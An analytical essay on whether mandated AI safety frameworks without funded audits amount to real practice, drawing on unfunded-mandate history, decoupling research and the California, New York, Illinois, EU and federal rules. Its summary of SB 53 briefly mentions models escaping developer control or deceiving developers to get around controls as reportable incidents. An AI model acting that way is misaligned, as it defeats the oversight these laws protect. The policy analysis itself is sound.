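# Mandated AI safety frameworks without funded audits: real practice or only paperwork?

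## What is an unfunded mandate, and what counts as compliance on paper only?

An unfunded mandate is a legal duty that comes without money for the work it requires. The term comes from American federalism, where states and towns used it to complain about the federal government, but the problem is more general. An organisation can adopt a policy that the law requires without changing its daily conduct if nobody has the means, or much reason, to carry the policy out. Several governments now require the largest developers of artificial intelligence to write, publish and follow a plan for managing severe risks from their models, but the laws often provide little or no money for anyone to check that they do. Older mandates, especially laws against school bullying, give some evidence of what to expect.

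One well-documented case is New Jersey's Anti-Bullying Bill of Rights Act, which took effect in the 2011–12 school year. It required every school district to adopt a policy on how its schools would respond to bullying, run prevention programmes and train staff in them. Each district had to appoint an anti-bullying coordinator, and each school had to appoint a specialist and a "safety team". The Act also created a Bullying Prevention Fund to pay for training, but the legislature put no money in it. Allamuchy, a district of about 400 pupils, took the matter to the state's Council on Local Mandates, which can void unfunded state requirements.

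The NJ Council on Local Mandates' *Allamuchy Township Board of Education* (2012) records small costs. A prevention programme cost $6,000, of which a parent-teacher organisation and a local foundation had covered about $4,000, and updates would cost $1,000 a year. The district also expected to pay stipends of up to $4,000 for a specialist and $2,000 for a teacher on a safety team. Francis Gavin, the school board's president, acknowledged in WHYY's *As unfunded mandate, N.J. anti-bullying law in jeopardy* that this might not be a lot of money to a large district, but his district was small.

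In *Anti-Bullying Law Unfunded Mandate, N.J. Council Rules*, Shah (2012) reported that Valerie Vainieri Huttle, a sponsor of the bill, answered that the law did not oblige schools to spend more, since a counsellor already on the payroll could serve as the specialist. Her argument had some merit, since Allamuchy's own coordinator was an administrator whose appointment added no direct expense. But the duties still took staff time. The New Jersey School Boards Association, which represents the districts and so has a stake in the argument, made the opposing case in testimony (NJSBA, 2023). It cited a state task force's count of over 13,000 reported incidents in the law's first school year, and argued that the workload had turned the posts of specialist and coordinator into full-time jobs. The Council had ruled for Allamuchy in January 2012, and the legislature had responded that March with $1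 million for the whole state.

We can compare Allamuchy with a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models (each law sets its own threshold). The developer must publish a safety framework, a document that says how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do about them. For example, a framework might commit the company to test how much each new model would help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back release until certain safeguards are in place. The company can afford to hire people for this work, but the law may not fund anyone to check whether the tests took place and whether anyone acted on the results.

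### The original meaning of the term

The Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021) begins its history in the 1970s and 1980s. Until then, the federal government had mostly influenced the states through grants, which they could refuse. State and local officials complained that it now relied increasingly on compulsion, through civil or criminal penalties or the loss of federal funds for noncompliance. The new programmes became known as unfunded mandates. Critics of business regulation then borrowed the idea, arguing that a rule that costs a firm money is a mandate too. By the early 1990s, the bills before Congress covered mandates on both governments and businesses.

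The landmark U.S. law on unfunded mandates is Congress' *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995*, whose stated aim is "to curb the practice of imposing unfunded Federal mandates on States and local governments". Under its definitions, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 2—The Congress*, a provision that would impose an "enforceable duty" on state, local or tribal governments is a federal intergovernmental mandate, and one that would impose such a duty on companies or individuals is a federal private sector mandate. The definitions mostly exclude conditions attached to federal aid and duties that come with joining a voluntary programme. Congress can also create a mandate by cutting the money it had authorised for an existing duty.

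The Act allows unfunded mandates but requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of a mandate in a committee's bill if it exceeds a threshold, originally $50 million a year for governments and $100 million for the private sector. A member of either chamber can then raise a point of order, a procedural objection that lets the chamber decline to consider the bill, but the Congressional Research Service explains that this is available only for mandates on governments. A company facing an expensive duty gets only the estimate. The Act does not cover state laws, and New Jersey's Council applied a clause of the state's own constitution.

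A federal statute requiring AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks would fit the definition of a private sector mandate. Hardly anyone would conclude that taxpayers should reimburse the developers, so the lack of funding in this sense is not a serious problem. A bigger problem is that the Act's "direct costs" include only what the regulated party must spend to comply, and leave out what a government must spend to ensure compliance. For AI law, the term "unfunded mandate" should therefore also cover a duty that has no money for enforcement or checking.

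### Whose money is missing

A mandate can lack money for three things. The first is the work itself, which in a school means training, stipends and the hours an investigation takes, and at an AI developer means salaries and computing time for tests. The second is public enforcement. An enforcement budget is the money and staff a public body uses to investigate and penalise breaches. The third is external review, in which people the developer does not employ examine its conduct or claims. An audit is a formal external review against a stated standard. Someone has to pay for external review, whether the state, the developer or a charity.

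Interviews with American charities show why these shortages do different damage. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) asked the leaders of nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area what had become of their strategic plans, which set out an organisation's goals and how it will reach them. The head of an infertility support group recalled lofty decisions that came to nothing because the group could not afford to hire anyone. "They were just fantasies," she said. The director of a youth centre updated a plan once a year because other people wanted to see one, and admitted, "I don't really get it yet." A grant might have let the support group carry out its plan, but it would probably have done little for the youth centre, whose director did not believe in the plan. Researchers call the first problem a lack of capacity and the second a lack of will.

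Schools under anti-bullying laws typically lacked money for the work, and the state agencies overseeing them had little for enforcement. Rich AI developers can pay for the work, but the enforcer and the outside reviewer may lack funding. The question is therefore more whether developers are willing to comply than whether they are able to. Even a rich developer, though, may lack time before a launch or tests that reliably detect what it is looking for. A developer can also pay its own reviewer, but that raises the question of how independent the reviewer is.

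### Terms for the gap between policy and result

Symbolic compliance means adopting the policies, offices or documents a law calls for without changing the conduct the law is meant to change. A school complies symbolically if it names its counsellor as anti-bullying specialist and posts the policy on its website but handles complaints as it did before. Substantive compliance means doing in practice what the law or the adopted policy requires, as when that counsellor investigates the complaints and the school acts on what she finds. Neither definition depends on motive, so a school can comply symbolically because its staff are overworked or because they never intended to change anything.

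Earlier research found the same contrast in companies that were responding to outside pressure rather than a law. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, followed large American corporations that were pressed, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, to show that they had their managers under control. One accepted way to show this was to adopt a programme to buy back the company's own shares. Some firms adopted a programme and bought the shares, while others adopted one so loosely linked to their actual investments that it remained largely symbolic. Researchers can trace share purchases much more easily than most of what a school or an AI developer does about safety.

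Organisational sociologists call such separations "decoupling", and Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* distinguishes two forms. A policy–practice gap exists when an organisation does not carry out its policy, as when a developer's framework promises a test before every release but the developer skips the test for one release. A means–ends gap exists when an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its purpose, as when the developer runs every test on its list but the tests miss a dangerous ability.

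The interviews with charities give a rough idea of how common the policy–practice gap can be. Of the 80 nonprofits whose directors could discuss their strategic plan in detail, Bromley and colleagues classed 24, or 30%, as having a plan that did not affect daily work. Some directors could not find the document, and descriptions of it included "doorstop". At 49 nonprofits, planning had become part of the routine. The study classed these as a form of means–ends decoupling, but it recorded only that planning had changed people's regular work, not whether the charity then served its clients better or worse. These findings come from directors' own accounts of a management tool, so the 30% figure does not predict how often organizations would comply only on paper with a law that carries penalties.

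Bromley and Powell thought the means–ends gap was the more widespread and consequential of the two. They argued that when it is hard to see whether an activity works, organisations add internal structures to monitor it, reform themselves endlessly and often divert resources from their core goals. If they are right, strictly enforcing a poor policy can make matters worse, because it produces more of an activity that does not help.

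Implementation fidelity is the degree to which people carry out a policy as written. The concept comes from research on health and social programmes. *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) divides it into content, coverage, frequency and duration, meaning whether the right things happened, to everyone they were meant for, as often and for as long as the design required. In one of the paper's examples, a residential programme for adolescents with drug problems, only about half the required time went into the prescribed activities, according to staff time logs.

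Carroll and colleagues note that without such a measurement, evaluators cannot tell whether a policy was ignored or does not work. If bullying does not fall after a state passes a law, for example, schools may have ignored the law, or they may have followed it faithfully without effect. In the first case the law needs money or enforcement, and in the second it needs rewriting.

They also report that people follow detailed instructions more closely than vague ones. In one study, family doctors were almost twice as likely to follow clear and specific recommendations as loose ones, though the doctors themselves supplied the data on what they did. This is a problem for safety frameworks because the developer writes the document its conduct will be measured against. If a framework promises a named test at a named stage, an outsider could in principle show that the developer broke that promise.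 But a promise to "consider" risks is almost impossible to break, so a developer could score perfect fidelity to its framework while doing very little.

### Telling practice from paperwork

Prosecutors face this problem when a company under investigation points to its compliance department. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether it has adequate resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The guidance deals with corporate crime and warns that its questions are neither a checklist nor a formula. But most of them also apply to schools and AI developers, and they suggest signs that an outsider could look for.

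**Staff and money assigned.** The guidance directs prosecutors to ask whether compliance staff are numerous and senior enough, whether management has refused their requests for resources, and how their technology compares with what the company uses to pursue market opportunities. In a school, the equivalent is a specialist with hours set aside for the job. For an AI developer, it would be the people and computing power reserved for safety tests, compared with those used to build the next model. A lack of funding is strong evidence of paperwork, but adequate funding proves much less, since an organisation can hire people to look after its documents. Bromley and colleagues quote the scholar Michael Power, who saw new in-house units set up to manage an outside audit as a first sign of decoupling.

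**Decisions changed or delayed.** Prosecutors are to ask whether compliance concerns ever led to deals that were "stopped, modified, or further scrutinized". A school might change who supervises a corridor after an investigation, and an AI developer might postpone a release or add an unplanned safeguard. Such changes are better evidence than a budget because the organisation gave up something it wanted. They still need a record of why they were made, because companies also postpone products for many commercial reasons. An unbroken run of on-schedule releases doesn't prove neglect, as the tests may have found nothing to worry about.

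The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to treat misconduct as a strong indicator that a compliance programme was working if the programme caught it in time for the company to report and repair it. Misconduct does not by itself show that the programme failed. Prosecutors also look at what the company did about the causes and whether it disciplined anyone. A developer that discloses a missed test and explains how it changed its procedure therefore gives better evidence of real practice than one that reports no breaches, because a blank record can mean either good conduct or that nobody looked.

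**Outcomes improved.** This sign matters most and is the hardest to interpret. A high number of reports can mean more bullying or better reporting. NJSBA attributed the unprecedented 13,000 reports in New Jersey after the law to a new sensitivity to such incidents, which is roughly what one would hope to see if schools were taking the law seriously. Surveys of pupils can partly get around this problem. It is worse for AI developers, because the harms that frameworks are meant to prevent are severe and, so far as anyone can tell, rare. One would expect most years to pass without a catastrophe whether or not the framework was real. Judging a framework therefore depends mainly on evidence of changed decisions and corrected breaches, which an outsider can see only if the developer discloses them or lets someone in to look.

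## What must AI developers do under the framework laws, and who is paid to check?

By late 2026 three American states, California, New York and Illinois, had passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. California's law, SB 53, came first. New York rewrote its law to bring it closer to California's, and Illinois modelled its law on both. The European Union also has rules, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. Under the state and European rules, developers write their own frameworks, but the rules differ in who checks that developers follow them and who pays.

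### What California requires

SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must report serious incidents and publish a short notice with each model, with details such as the model's release date and intended uses.

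The Act is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

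A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and how it protects its model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy. The Act does not dictate what the developer's approach must be. For example, the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but a developer could apparently satisfy this requirement by writing that it plans to use them rarely. Legislative staff called the bill "very light-touch" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and noted that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

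The developer must, however, follow its own framework. If the framework requires a test before every release and the developer skips one, it has broken state law, even if nobody is harmed. This is the Act's strongest provision, because it turns previously voluntary commitments into legal duties. But the developer can change the framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

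With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but it must describe what it removed and keep the unredacted version for five years. For models it uses only inside the company, it sends summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

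The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. A large developer would break the ban if it announced that it had completed every promised test when it knew it had not. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a prosecutor has to show more than that a statement was wrong.

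Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model is the only category that does not require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The office must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027.

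Employees are the other source of information. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who has used it. But an employee is covered only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

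A large developer that breaks the Act faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. That maximum is no more than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. The Act does not specify whether skipping a test for five models is one violation or five, which could greatly change the total penalty.

SB 53 does not require anyone to inspect developers. The Office of Emergency Services reads what companies and the public send it, and the Attorney General can investigate and sue if there is reason to. A skipped test would therefore come to light mainly if an employee reported it, an incident exposed it, or an outsider noticed inconsistencies in the company's publications.

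### How the audit clause disappeared

California had twice come close to requiring outside audits. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have created a Board of Frontier Models to set auditing standards and required developers to hire a third-party auditor to check their compliance. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General could have demanded unredacted records. A developer whose model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

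Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence, and he convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 still had an audit clause. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that large developers would have had to retain an independent auditor at least once a year from January 2030. The auditor would have assessed whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety protocol, as the bill then called the framework, and sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing. An auditor who broke the rules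 could have been penalized up to $10,000 per violation.

The amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the clause. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and replaced public disclosure of assessments of models used internally with confidential summaries. Business groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic, one of the companies it would regulate, supported it. The new text appeared so late that committee staff warned some groups might not have had time to revise their positions. The Assembly passed the bill a week after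 the amendments, 45 to 7.

California has not yet missed any audits, since they would have begun only in 2030, but removing the clause took away a fixed deadline. That deadline would have given developers a reason to keep records that an auditor could use, and given audit firms a reason to hire people who understand the tests. The removal also means that the clause's supporters, rather than its opponents, now have to go back to the legislature to change the law.

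### Who pays for enforcement in California

When SB 53 passed, it looked like an unfunded mandate on the state's own enforcers. The state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to need $1.1 million in the 2025–26 fiscal year and $2 million a year after that for outside consultants and eight staff (attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries). The department told the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations that it could implement the bill only with new money. But the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), written for the final vote, has the entry "Appropriation: No".

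That entry needs some care because the bill created a duty in one year and the budget funded it in the next. The cost estimate was also out of date by the time of the vote. It described the July version, which would have sent the incident reports and audit summaries to the Department of Justice. The September amendments sent the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Staff later explained in the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) that nobody had estimated that office's costs because the amendments came so late.

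The governor then asked for money for both agencies in his 2026–27 budget. A Senate subcommittee approved the two requests in May 2026, each by a 2–1 vote, and the final agreement followed in June. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists $2.2 million and eight posts for the Department of Justice, falling to $2.1 million in later years, and $618,000 a year and two posts for the Office of Emergency Services. The total is about $2.8 million and ten posts in the first year. The Department of Technology, which must advise each year on whether the Act's definitions still fit the technology, separately asked for one post and $360,000 in one-time money for temporary help and consultants, according to the California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review.

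California's enforcers now have a budget, although the requests did not cover the first half of 2026, when the law was already in force. Whether it is enough depends on what we expect them to do. Eight people could probably read the published frameworks of a handful of companies, follow up whistleblowers' reports and prepare a lawsuit. The department also kept all eight posts after losing the job of collecting incident reports, which should leave more time for enforcement. But it asked for lawyers and analysts in a consumer protection section, who would need outside experts to judge whether a test for biological weapons risk was any good. The two posts at the Office of Emergency Services, funded at slightly less than $668,000, are for setting up and running the reporting channels.

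The money for enforcing SB 53 also comes from an unusual source. California typically charges an industry fees that cover the full cost of regulating it, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), a review of the Department of Justice's spending by the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser. Doctors, accountants and other licensed professionals pay for the entire $757 million budget of the department that oversees them. SB 53 imposes no such fee, so its enforcement is funded from the General Fund, the state's main pot of tax revenue, which also pays for schools, prisons and many other services. The Legislative Analyst's Office, writing about gun regulation, warned that the state's deficits left no room for new ongoing commitments from that fund.

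A fee would be a small expense for the developers. If five large developers split the $2.8 million equally, each would pay about $560,000, or roughly 0.1% of the lowest revenue that puts a company in the category. The fee would also make the enforcement budget less vulnerable in a bad year. A compulsory charge set by law gives a company much less leverage over the regulator than a contract it can decline to renew, which lessens the usual worry that a regulator may become too close to the companies that fund it.

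### New York builds an office and Illinois requires audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought the original text imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, made the law more like California's, with a published framework as its main requirement, but kept some important differences.

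The main one is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can make rules. California's Attorney General had a narrower rulemaking power, but the September amendments removed it. New York might therefore be able to address vague frameworks without a new statute, for example by specifying how much detail a developer must give about its tests. The office will also receive developers' reports and, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, share enforcement with the state's Attorney General.

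New York does not require an annual outside audit. Its advantage is a regulator with an ongoing role, which can build expertise and compare different companies' reports. The Department of Financial Services has long billed the firms it supervises for its operating costs. If it does the same with AI developers, they will pay for the office that oversees them. How much the office checks will still depend on how many people it hires and whether they understand the models.

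Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Like California's main duties, the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

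Each year, the developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with its own framework. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. A summary of the findings and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive them. The law also covers the auditor's access and keeping the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

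The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so the audits do not depend on a state budget. But even an auditor who owns no shares in the developer has an interest in being hired again next year.

The audit is also limited in scope. If the auditor checks compliance with the framework, the audit can reveal a policy–practice gap, such as a promised test that never took place. It may not reveal a means–ends gap, in which the company ran every test but the tests missed the danger. A developer with a vague framework might pass easily. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) correctly describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, but the auditor verifies only whether the company followed its own framework.

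Illinois is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the Attorney General can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Private audits do not remove the need for public money, because if an auditor finds a breach, someone in the Attorney General's office still has to read the report and decide whether to sue.

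The Illinois audits may also help other states. A developer will probably publish one framework for the whole country, since keeping different promises in each state would be awkward. In that case, an Illinois audit that found a skipped test would also give California's Attorney General evidence of a breach of SB 53. California would then get some of the benefit of the audit clause it dropped from its own bill, two years earlier than planned.

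### The European Union's rules

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate such models, assess and reduce their risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A developer can show that it complies by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose signatories commit to writing and following a safety framework.

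The code also commits them to having independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and cannot find anyone qualified. Unlike the Illinois auditor, these evaluators examine what the model can do. They might find a dangerous ability that the developer's own tests missed, but they would not necessarily learn whether the company followed its procedures. The developer has to arrange the evaluation, so it would usually pay here too.

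The European Commission's AI Office has much stronger powers than any of the American enforcers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the limit would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

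The EU budget pays for the office. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but fewer are available to check frontier developers, because the office also promotes AI research and industry and works on other parts of the Act. Still, a public body that can inspect a model's internals and test it can find problems without relying on a whistleblower.

### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

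The only federal arrangement in place is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

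Oddly, the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are. Until then, the auditors may have little to measure the companies against except the companies' own policies. Because the Accord is voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure rather than a statutory fine.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, which comes closest to the resident inspectors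 that some other industries have. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is lighter and sets no binding federal safety standards. None is law, and Congress would have to fund the new regulator as well as create it.

### Is disclosure a sensible first step?

Supporters of SB 53 had a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. In a letter reproduced by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that companies were managing severe risks without any duty to tell the public how, or to report serious incidents. The bill required little more than the leading developers already did voluntarily, so it would cost them little. It would also stop a company from quietly abandoning its commitments when a competitor pulled ahead. The legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently.

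Requiring disclosure also avoids writing the wrong rules into law. Tests for dangerous abilities are new and change quickly, so a statute that prescribed particular tests could soon force companies to spend time on ones that are no longer useful. If every developer has to publish its approach, regulators can compare them and learn which seem to work before requiring anything more specific. An auditor also needs a written commitment to check conduct against, so it makes sense for the framework to come before the audit.

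The argument against relying on disclosure is that the developer writes the promise, is responsible for keeping it, and reports on whether it did. The experts Newsom convened compared AI transparency with the tobacco industry's history of concealing what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. They used the comparison to argue for disclosure, but it also shows the weakness of disclosure alone, because a company willing to hide its research might also leave the damaging part out of a mandatory summary. A ban on false statements deters this only if there is some chance of being caught.

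SB 53 could also make frameworks vaguer over time, even at companies that take safety seriously, because a developer can be penalised for breaking a specific promise but not for declining to make one. Audits like those in Illinois would not fix this and might make it worse, since they raise the chance that someone notices a broken promise. New York's power to make rules, or an evaluator who tests the model itself, seems a better remedy.

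Readers may also take a published framework as proof of safety. In his SB 1047 veto, Newsom worried that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". His concern was about smaller models that the bill left out, but it applies at least as well to unchecked frameworks.

Much of the disagreement is about how often a breach would come to light without an inspection. Disclosure with a small enforcement team might catch the most serious breaches if safety staff are willing to report what they see and outside researchers read the published documents closely, but it will not if staff fear for their careers or cannot see what other teams are doing. The supporters' own letter described the experts' report as resting on "trust but verify". Under SB 53, California trusts developers to comply and has paid for some people to respond when they don't, but since the September amendments it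 has had no date for starting routine verification. SB 53 is therefore hard to defend as a first step, unless one counts on Illinois or the federal government to take the next.

The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Main duty | Outside reviewer | Who pays the reviewer | Enforcer | Enforcement budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | None required | No one | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | About $2.8 million and ten posts in 2026–27, from general taxation, including the incident-reporting office |
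| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Publish a framework; report incidents | No annual audit; a new state office receives reports | The state office's funders | New office and Attorney General | Depends on the new office's size; its parent department usually bills the firms it supervises |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Independent auditor every year from 2028 | The developer | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Depends on state funding for the Attorney General and emergency agency |
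| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risk; signatories follow a framework | External evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the AI Office can also test models | Usually the developer; the EU for the AI Office's own tests | European Commission; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU budget; more than 125 AI Office staff in 2025, for all its work |
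| White House Accord | Set up a safety team and hire an auditor | Outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | The developer | No statutory penalty | None needed for a voluntary pledge, but no public check either |
| Federal bills (not law) | Varies; one would require approval before release | Government evaluations | Depends on the final law | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Depends on Congress |

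## Why do organisations adopt policies they do not carry out?

Most of the framework laws depend on developers following documents they wrote themselves. Researchers give four main explanations for why organisations often fail to follow their own policies: the policy was for show, the law was too vague, breaking it was cheaper than obeying it, or the people responsible lacked the means. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct.

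### Policies adopted for acceptance

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations have departments, plans and rules largely because society expects them. Sociologists had assumed that the purpose was to coordinate the work, but field researchers kept finding that people broke the rules and did not carry out the decisions. A firm without a personnel department looks badly run, whether or not one would improve its hiring. Organisations that meet these expectations find it easier to get loans and donations, and are more likely to survive. Meyer and Rowan called the shared beliefs behind the expectations "myths". They listed safety departments among the units that accountants value by outside convention, whether or not the units measurably contribute to output.

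A structure that an organisation adopts to gain acceptance can get in the way of its work. A government curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a particular class. Close checks would only document the mismatch, so managers leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and make inspection a formality. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often go along with this by accepting credentials at face value, and everyone assumes that the others are acting in good faith. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, add that such an organisation will try to avoid or at least control scrutiny, because a close inspection would expose it.

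If Meyer and Rowan are right, the gap between policy and practice should be widest where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. They contrasted cars, which customers and governments can inspect, with high school graduates, who are harder to assess. They grouped research and development units with schools, which suggests that safety research at an AI developer belongs in that group too.

Their article offered a theory but no data of its own. Some of the evidence came from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), a study of personnel practices in 52 American organisations during and after the civil rights movement of the 1960s. No civil rights law required employers to give non-union staff a formal way to appeal against managers' decisions, but such procedures spread anyway. A separate survey she cites found them at about a third of companies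 with 100 or more employees in 1984, up from 10–15% in 1979. Large organisations and those closest to the public sector felt the most pressure to adopt them. This fits the idea that employers wanted to look fair, although Edelman conceded that this motive would be very difficult to separate from a desire for efficiency or control.

### Vague laws and visible structures

Edelman argued in *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) that organisations can change what a law means, and she developed the idea in her book *Working Law* (2016).

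The process begins with a vague law. *Organizations and Law*, from Talking About Organizations, explains that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define it, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights* (2018), a review of Edelman's book, the sociologist Frank Dobbin writes that personnel managers and diversity consultants exaggerated the legal risk and sold employers measures that a court could see, such as complaint procedures and diversity training. He adds that as these measures spread, managers came to regard them as obligatory.

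Employers who faced lawsuits then pointed to these measures as evidence of fairness. Judges at first mentioned harassment complaint procedures only occasionally. Later they treated the procedures as relevant, and in two 1998 decisions the Supreme Court accepted them as part of a defence. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help determine what counts as obeying it. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies had become symbols of compliance that influenced judges' understanding of the law.

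Dobbin concludes that a judge can now ignore evidence of widespread harassment and check only that the employer has a grievance procedure. The 1998 decisions are stricter than that, since an employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. The dispute is over how closely judges examine whether that care was genuine. Dobbin also accepts that symbolic measures sometimes promote equal opportunity, but he objects that employers keep them because they help in court, whether or not they are effective in the workplace.

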